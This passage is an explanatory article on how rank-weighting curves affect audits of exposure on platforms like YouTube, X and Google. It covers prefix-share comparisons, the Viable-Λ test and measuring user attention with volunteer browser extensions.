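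*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) found something similar with a parameter that sets how much emphasis to give makers who receive little exposure. Some methods led at every setting, while others changed places. The parameter weights makers rather than slots, so the result is only a parallel, but it also shows that testing a single setting can miss a reversal in ranking.

### What auditors choose, and why

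Auditors haven't settled on one practice. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025), a recent audit included in the table, collected 9.79 million posts from X's "For You" feed with 120 sock puppets around the 2024 US election.

| Audit | Platform | Items scored | Weighting | Reason given, or check made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlein and colleagues | YouTube recommendations and search | Top 10 of each, when measuring the effect of viewing history | Equal for recommendations, linear for search | A plain average suits short, unordered lists |
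| Haroon and colleagues | YouTube homepage | 1 and 8 | Cut-offs | Eight videos are visible without scrolling |
| *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* | YouTube search | 10 to 50 | Linear | Higher videos should count for more; most traffic goes to the first page |
| Hernandes and Corsi | Google News tab | One page, about 12 on average | Equal and geometric | People see, click and trust higher links more |
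| Rönnback and colleagues | Four search engines | 10 | Equal | Checked each slot separately for a trend |
| Ye and colleagues | X "For You" feed | About 500 to 700 per session | Geometric | People are more likely to see earlier posts |
| Jamie and colleagues | TikTok search | Up to 25 | Equal and 1/r | Tests whether misinformation clusters near the top |

The reasons given for weighting generally explain why attention should fall lower in the feed, but not why it should follow the chosen curve. Ye and colleagues do explain theirs. Research on TikTok and YouTube had found that the top 20% of an account's videos get more than 70% of its views, so they assumed that the first 20% of posts in a feed get 70% of the attention. But the research finding compares the popularity of videos and doesn't measure how far people scroll. For a feed of 500 posts, the resulting curve gives the 59th post half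 the weight of the first and implies that people see about 83 posts per session on average. That may be roughly right for a heavy user, but view counts can't show whether it is.

Haroon and colleagues' reason for counting eight videos is easier to defend, because anyone can check how many fit on the screen. It justifies a cut-off at eight without any claim about how attention falls from the first video to the eighth. The audits by Jamie and colleagues and by Rönnback and colleagues need the least justification for a particular curve, since they use position to test whether weighting would matter. Rampisela makes a related criticism of fairness research, that researchers often propose and adopt measures without analysing how robust they are.

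### When the choice matters

Because weighting changes a share only when the category clusters near one end of the list, average slots show when a comparison between two platforms would reverse under linear weights. Call the equal-weight shares s_A and s_B. On lists of equal length, the first platform has the higher linear share when

s_A (n + 1 − r̄_A) > s_B (n + 1 − r̄_B).

Suppose both platforms show lists of ten, and the second platform's category items are spread evenly, with an average slot of 5.5. If the second platform has 10% more category items than the first, the first looks worse under linear weights once its items average slot 4.9 or closer to the top, a shift of little more than half a slot. If the second platform has 50% more, the first platform's items would have to average slot 2.7 or closer to the top, which is much less likely. Whether a small gap between platforms holds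 can therefore depend on the weighting curve, as in Gezici and colleagues' comparison of two search engines, while a large gap usually holds under any gentle curve.

Clustering at the very top needs separate attention because the linear formula treats a move from slot 2 to slot 1 like any other one-slot move. On the YouTube homepage, and in the up-next slot in 2019, the first video was quite different from the ones after it. Steep weighting curves would capture most of that difference and gentle ones would dilute it, so two weighted scores could differ from each other here as much as either differs from the plain average.

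When a category is rare, its items can also appear clustered by chance. If 1% of recommendations are misinformation, 100 lists of ten contain about ten such items. Even if each is equally likely to appear in any slot, their average position will typically be about 0.9 slots from the middle of the list. That moves the linear share about 17% above or below the equal-weight share, so an auditor with so few items can't conclude from a gap of that size that the platform placed misinformation higher or lower.

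## Reporting results that do not rest on one curve

An auditor can show how much a result depends on the weighting curve by adding a few columns to a table for other plausible curves. Sometimes every plausible curve gives the same answer. If not, the auditor can work out how far down the list people would have to read for the answer to change, and then try to find out how far they do read.

### Every falling curve is an average of prefix shares

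As before, B(k) is the prefix share at k. Any rank-weighted share is a weighted average of these prefix shares, as long as the weights never increase from one slot to the next.

To see why, set w_(n+1) = 0 and write the weight of slot r as the sum of all the drops in weight from that slot onwards:

w_r = (w_r − w_(r+1)) + (w_(r+1) − w_(r+2)) + … + (w_n − w_(n+1)).

The drop after slot k is part of the weight of every slot from 1 to k. If we substitute these sums into Σ w_r x_r and collect the terms by drop, the drop after slot k multiplies x_1 + … + x_k, which equals k B(k). So

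Σ w_r x_r = c_1 B(1) + c_2 B(2) + … + c_n B(n), where c_k = k(w_k − w_(k+1)).

None of the coefficients is negative, because the weights never rise. The coefficients also sum to 1, because if every item belongs to the category, the weighted share and all the prefix shares equal 1. Mathematicians call this rearrangement Abel summation. *When Greedy Is Sorting* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) applies it to a score that rewards variety in search results.

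If people read from the top and then stop, c_k is the fraction of all looks that come from people who stopped after slot k. This is because the drop in weight after slot k is proportional to the number of people who stop there, and each of them has seen k items. Choosing a curve therefore means choosing a mix of people who stop early and people who read further.

If one list has a prefix share at least as high as another's at every k, then every curve that never rises gives it a score at least as high. The converse also holds, because if the first list's prefix share is lower at some k, a cut-off at that k gives the second list a higher score. Comparing the n prefix shares therefore replaces checking every such curve.

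Lists A and B fail the test:

| First k slots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| List B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 30% |

List A's prefix share is at least as high as List B's up to k = 4 and no higher than List B's from k = 5 onwards. The curves rank the lists differently because they put different amounts of weight on each side of this crossing.

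| Curve | Weight on prefixes where A leads (1 to 3) | Weight on ties (4, 6, 7, 8) | Weight on prefixes where B leads (5, 9, 10) | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0% | 0% | 100% | −10.0 |
| Linear | 11% | 45% | 44% | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 18% | 12% | 69% | +5.2 |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 20% | 34% | 46% | +5.3 |
| Prefix average | 30% | 40% | 30% | +14.2 |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 10% | +42.0 |

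List A can score higher even if the prefixes where it leads carry less total weight, because its leads are larger. It is ahead by 100, 50 and 33 percentage points on the first three prefixes, while List B is never ahead by more than 20. The logarithmic curve puts 64% of its weight on the category's share of the full ten-item list, which is the same as the equal-weight share.

Suppose List C has category items in slots 1, 5 and 9. At every k, its prefix share is at least as high as that of either other list. An auditor can therefore report, without choosing a weighting curve, that List C exposes people to at least as much of the category as either of them.

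### Using partial knowledge

Even when two lists cross, knowing a little about readers may settle the comparison. If nearly everybody looks at the first four slots, those slots have equal weights, and c_1, c_2 and c_3 are all zero. Only the prefixes from k = 4 onwards then matter, and List B has at least as many category items in each of them. So List B exposes people to at least as much of the category, however attention changes further down. If instead nobody reads past slot 4, List A exposes people to at least as much of the category as List B.

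The same reasoning gives a range for a single list, because a weighted average must lie between the smallest and largest of the numbers it averages. List A's share is between 20% and 100% under any falling curve, and List B's is between 0% and 40%. If everyone looks at the first four slots, the ranges narrow to 20–33% for List A and 25–40% for List B. List B can't score lower than List A in this case, even though the ranges overlap, because the same curve applies to both lists. If an auditor published only the ranges, readers could wrongly conclude that either list might score higher.

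An audit averages many lists, and the rule applies to the average prefix shares if the lists have the same length. Sampling noise is a bigger problem. With 100 lists and a category at 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points for the first slot and, if the items are independent, about 1.3 points for all ten. The curves for two platforms can easily appear to cross near the top by chance. The auditor should resample whole accounts to put a confidence band around the difference at every k, and shouldn't treat a small reversal at k = 1 as a real disagreement.

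Published audits often omit the prefixes a reader would need to check a result under other curves. Haroon and colleagues found that the YouTube homepage showed more matching videos to very right-wing puppets than to very left-wing ones, both in the first slot and over the first eight. If the same were true at every k from 2 to 7, the result would hold under every falling curve over those eight slots, but the results at k = 1 and k = 8 alone can't show this.

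An auditor comparing many platforms can count the comparisons that hold under every curve. Liu and colleagues report this kind of count for a different uncertainty. Their score uses the best possible ranking as a reference point, but the usual software only approximates that ranking. They put bounds on the error and found that 1,069 of 1,074 published orderings of pairs of search systems held for every value within the bounds.

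The rule works only if attention falls from each slot to the next, which isn't true in a row of thumbnails. The auditor can fix this by renumbering the slots in order of attention. For the top row in the film-choice experiment, that order is first, fifth, fourth, third, second. Renumbering doesn't help if people stop when they find something they like, because then no fixed set of weights fits every list.

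### Other comparisons without a single curve

Fairness researchers also check prefixes, but they tend to combine the results into one number. Raj and Ekstrand describe a measure that compares a group's share of the first 10, 20, 30 and so on items with a target, then adds up the gaps with logarithmic discounts. They left it out of their experiments because it could not handle missing group labels. Another measure averages, over all prefixes, the probability that chance alone would put as few members of a protected group in the prefix as it actually contains, or fewer. Both measures require a choice of weights, which reporting each prefix separately would avoid.

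*Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (Diaz and Ferraro, 2022) compares two rankings by the position of their first relevant item, then their second, and so on, rather than by shares at each depth. The comparison of the nth items counts as one vote from a user who wants exactly n relevant items. In a content audit, the voter would be someone harmed after n category items.

List A reaches its first category item sooner (slot 1 against slot 4), but List B reaches its second sooner (slot 5 against slot 6) and is the only list with a third, so List B wins by two votes to one. If one list wins every vote that isn't tied, its prefix share is also at least as high at every k, so the two methods agree on clear cases. In mixed cases, the vote counts each comparison equally, and an auditor would have to defend that choice just as they would a curve. But Diaz and Ferraro found that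 the vote distinguished between systems much better than standard scores, which nearly ignore differences low in the ranking.

### Separating selection from order

Subtracting the equal-weight share from a rank-weighted share leaves the part that is due to order. The auditor can then report a weighted score as two numbers that add up to it:

| Logarithmic curve | Selection (equal-weight share) | Order | Rank-weighted share |
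|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 20.0% | +9.8 points | 29.8% |
| List B | 30.0% | −5.4 points | 24.6% |
| A minus B | −10.0 points | +15.2 points | +5.2 points |

If a report says only that List A scores 5.2 points higher, readers can't tell that the first platform recommended less of the category but placed it so much higher that, if the curve is right, people saw more of it. The selection column is the same under every curve, so a critic who rejects the logarithm can still use it and discard the middle column.

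The order term depends on the curve, but its sign sometimes doesn't. The order term is the average of B(k) − B(n), weighted by the same coefficients c_k as in the identity above. List A's prefix share never falls below 20%, its share of the whole list, so no falling curve can make its order term negative. List B's prefix share is below its whole-list share of 30% at some depths and above it at others. Its order term is −5.4 points under the logarithmic curve and +10 points under a cut-off at five. An auditor could say that the first platform placed the category high, but couldn't be as firm about the second.

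One list is weak evidence of how a platform usually orders items. There are 45 ways to place two category items in ten slots, and five of them give a logarithmic share at least as high as List A's, so random ordering would produce such a share 11% of the time. With many lists, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the labels within each one and count how often the average order term is at least as large as the observed one.

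The split also depends on where collection stops. If the platform moves List B's last category item from slot 9 to slot 11, an audit of ten slots records less selection of the category, while an audit of twenty records a change of order. (An auditor who can see the pool that the platform chose from can go back one step further, as Kulshrestha and colleagues did with input and ranking bias on Twitter.)

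### The Viable-Λ test

Sapiezynski and colleagues turn the question round. Their Viable-Λ test looks for a pattern of attention under which a ranking would give a group its proportionate share, then asks whether real users behave that way. It needs five inputs:

- a label for each item, which can be a probability when group membership is uncertain
- a family of weighting curves with one or more adjustable parameters
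- a benchmark for the group's share, often its equal-weight share of the list
- a way to measure the distance between the weighted share and the benchmark
- the largest distance that the auditor will accept

The auditor calculates the weighted share for every allowed value of the parameter and keeps the values that bring the share close enough to the benchmark. If there are none, the ranking fails. Otherwise, the auditor compares the remaining values with evidence about how far people read, and the ranking fails if they don't match that evidence.

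In their case studies, the curve is geometric, with a chance λ of stopping after each item (1 − p in the earlier notation), and the distance is measured in standard errors. For List A, the benchmark is 20% and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or 12.6 points. With a limit of one standard error, the weighted share can be at most 32.6%. List A passes with p = 0.8, which gives a weighted share of 29.7%, and fails with p = 0.5, which gives 51.6%. It passes whenever p is above about 0.75, so the result depends on whether people read at least about four of the ten items on average.

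A small user study can narrow the range of λ. In Sapiezynski and colleagues' example, 16 people view 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 21 to 33 results, which puts λ between 1/33 and 1/21, or 0.030 and 0.048. (The paper prints the upper limit as 0.47, which would let in people who read only two results.)

### Three case studies

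The first case study used data from an earlier audit that had searched a résumé search engine for 35 job terms in 20 American cities. Sapiezynski and colleagues took the 412 lists with at least 100 candidates and used first names to estimate each candidate's probability of being male. They assumed that recruiters read between 10% and 50% of a list on average. At a limit of one standard error, 92% of the lists passed, about 6% failed because they under-represented women, and about 3% failed because they under-represented men. At two standard errors, every list passed.

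The failing lists can't literally be biased "regardless of the distribution function", as they claim, because every list passes under a completely flat curve when the benchmark is the list's own average. The failures depend on how flat a curve the search allowed. If the flattest one gave recruiters a 1 in 50 chance of stopping after each of 100 candidates, roughly 8% of randomly ordered lists would fail too. The overall failure rate is therefore little evidence of bias. The direction of the failures is more informative, since lists under-represented women more often than men at every reading depth tested.

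For the second case study, one of the researchers queried a dating service from a personal account every 15 minutes for a week. This produced 672 lists of 100 profiles, drawn from 4,407 people. Image software classified 13% of these people as Black, but Black profiles took up 16% of the average list, so the service over-represented them relative to that benchmark.

With the 16% benchmark, only the order within each list matters, and the result depends on how far people read. Most lists passed under every curve. Among the failures, steep curves produced more lists that under-represented Black profiles, because white profiles came first in 54% of lists but made up only 48% of profiles shown. When users read 30% to 45% of the list on average, more lists over-represented Black profiles, which were common in the other high slots. Averaging several lists before the test made failures rarer, although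 steeper curves required averaging more lists.

The third case study scored each website on first pages of Google results from −1 (only Democrats share it) to +1 (only Republicans do). Results for "financial regulation" were neutral under every curve. Results for "obamacare continue" leaned Republican under flat curves, because three came from strongly conservative sites, but Democratic under steep ones, because the first result and three of the first four leaned liberal. Results for "medicare reform" leaned Democratic under flat curves and Republican under steep ones, because a strongly conservative site ranked above results that were almost all Democratic-leaning. Sapiezynski and colleagues chose these three from 1,443 searches to illustrate the problem, so they show that a lean can flip but not how often.

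### What the search leaves out

A one-parameter geometric curve falls by the same proportion after every slot. It can't represent a sharp drop at the end of a screen, or the last result on a page getting more clicks than the one before it, which Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge. A list may pass or fail only because the right curve isn't in the family. The prefix-share test covers every falling curve, so it is safer for comparing two lists. A search within one family can show how far people would have to read for the answer to change.

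Taking the benchmark from the list causes a more serious problem in a content audit, because the test then ignores which items were selected. A list of only misinformation passes under every curve. Sapiezynski and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hiring. If a system ranks women low and an auditor sees only the top 100 of 1,000 candidates, a benchmark taken from those 100 is already too low. A content auditor needs a limit from outside the list, such as another platform's share or a regulator's target.

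The test also favors the platform, since the auditor searches for a curve that clears it, but a hostile critic could search the same family of curves for one that condemns it. The auditor can be fairer to both sides by publishing the reading depth at which the conclusion changes. For Lists A and B, this happens at an average depth of about seven items, and readers can judge whether people read that far.

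Later researchers mostly kept the score but dropped the search. Raj and Ekstrand named the score attention-weighted rank fairness and recommended it for single rankings, but warned that results are sensitive to the weights chosen. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), which reports on a shared test for search systems, uses the score with one set of attention weights and an outside target, halfway between the mix of groups among relevant documents and the mix in the world. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) gives the logarithmic curve as its example of attention weights, although Sapiezynski and colleagues had designed their method partly to avoid that curve. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) multiplies the score by a standard measure of relevance, which makes the attention curve's effect even harder to see.

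### Measuring attention with volunteers

The remaining option is to measure the curve. Platforms can do this best, but outsiders can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records the recommendations they receive and what they do next.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Whenever a participant opened a YouTube video, the extension saved a copy of the page, which usually listed 20 recommendations. The researchers collected about 8.3 million recommendations and could see which ones people followed. They classified channels as extremist, "alternative" (presenting discredited views as unfairly marginalised), mainstream news, or other.

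On pages showing an extremist video, 54.3% of all recommendations led to extremist or alternative channels, compared with 73.8% of the recommendations that participants followed. Participants there were thus about 2.4 times as likely to follow a recommendation to one of these channels as any other recommendation. On pages showing an alternative video, the figures were 50.3% and 53.7%, too close to show a clear difference.

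The gap on extremist pages could arise because YouTube put those recommendations higher or because the viewers wanted them. Chen and colleagues also break down the recommendations shown and followed by rank, which allows comparisons within a slot. If people follow recommendations in the same slot at different rates, the difference must come from the items or the viewers. Comparing different slots is harder because the extension records only the product of looking, trust and appeal (v_r t_r q_r in the click formula), and YouTube's ordering makes appeal vary with the slot.

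YouTube personalises its lists, so comparing clicks on the same video in different slots would mix the effect of position with differences in the video's appeal. YouTube may put the video first for the people most likely to want it and tenth for everyone else. Shuffling the list would solve this, and researchers may not need YouTube's help, because software on the user's device can reorder the list before it appears. The clicks would still reflect both whether people looked at an item and how much they trusted its ranking. An extension could get closer to measuring looking alone by recording which recommendations came onto the screen. That would give an upper limit on what people saw, since they may ignore some of the items that appeared.

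Volunteers may also behave differently when they know that software is tracking them. In the study's preprint, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) compared participants' browsing before and after installing the extension and found no detectable change in the share of time spent on alternative and extremist channels. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers, so they couldn't test how people scroll on phones.

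### Whose attention?

An average attention curve can mislead even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose half of users read two items and receive nothing from the category, while the other half read all ten items and half of those are in the category. Together, one user of each kind looks at 12 items, 5 of them in the category, so the true share of looks is 42%. But if the auditor averages the lists first, the category makes up 25% of every slot, so every weighting curve gives 25%.

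No curve can fix this, and neither can the prefix-share rule, because both apply one pattern of attention to everybody. The error arises when the people who read furthest also receive the most of the category. Something like this may happen on YouTube. In Chen and colleagues' data, 1.7% of participants (about 20 people) accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% (about seven people) for 80% of the time on extremist ones. The first group watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week and the second 16 hours, compared with 0.2 hours for all participants. These heavy viewers may also read further down each list, though their viewing times don't prove it, so an auditor shouldn't assume that they read like everyone else.

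The remedy is to weight each person's lists by that person's own attention before averaging, or at least to use separate attention curves for subscribers and everyone else. Panels are usually too small for this. Participants followed recommendations to alternative or extremist channels in 0.17% of about 1.1 million video views, or very roughly 1,900 times. That averages fewer than 100 clicks for each of 20 slots, and only about 7% of participants made those clicks. An attention curve for this group alone would be very uncertain.

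A panel is more useful when it is used to answer a narrower question. Deciding between Lists A and B doesn't require estimates of all ten examination probabilities. An extension might show that nearly all volunteers, including the heavy viewers, have the first four recommendations on their screen, and a small eye-tracking study might find that people look at those four about equally often. If so, the comparison favours List B under every curve that is level across the first four slots and falls after them.
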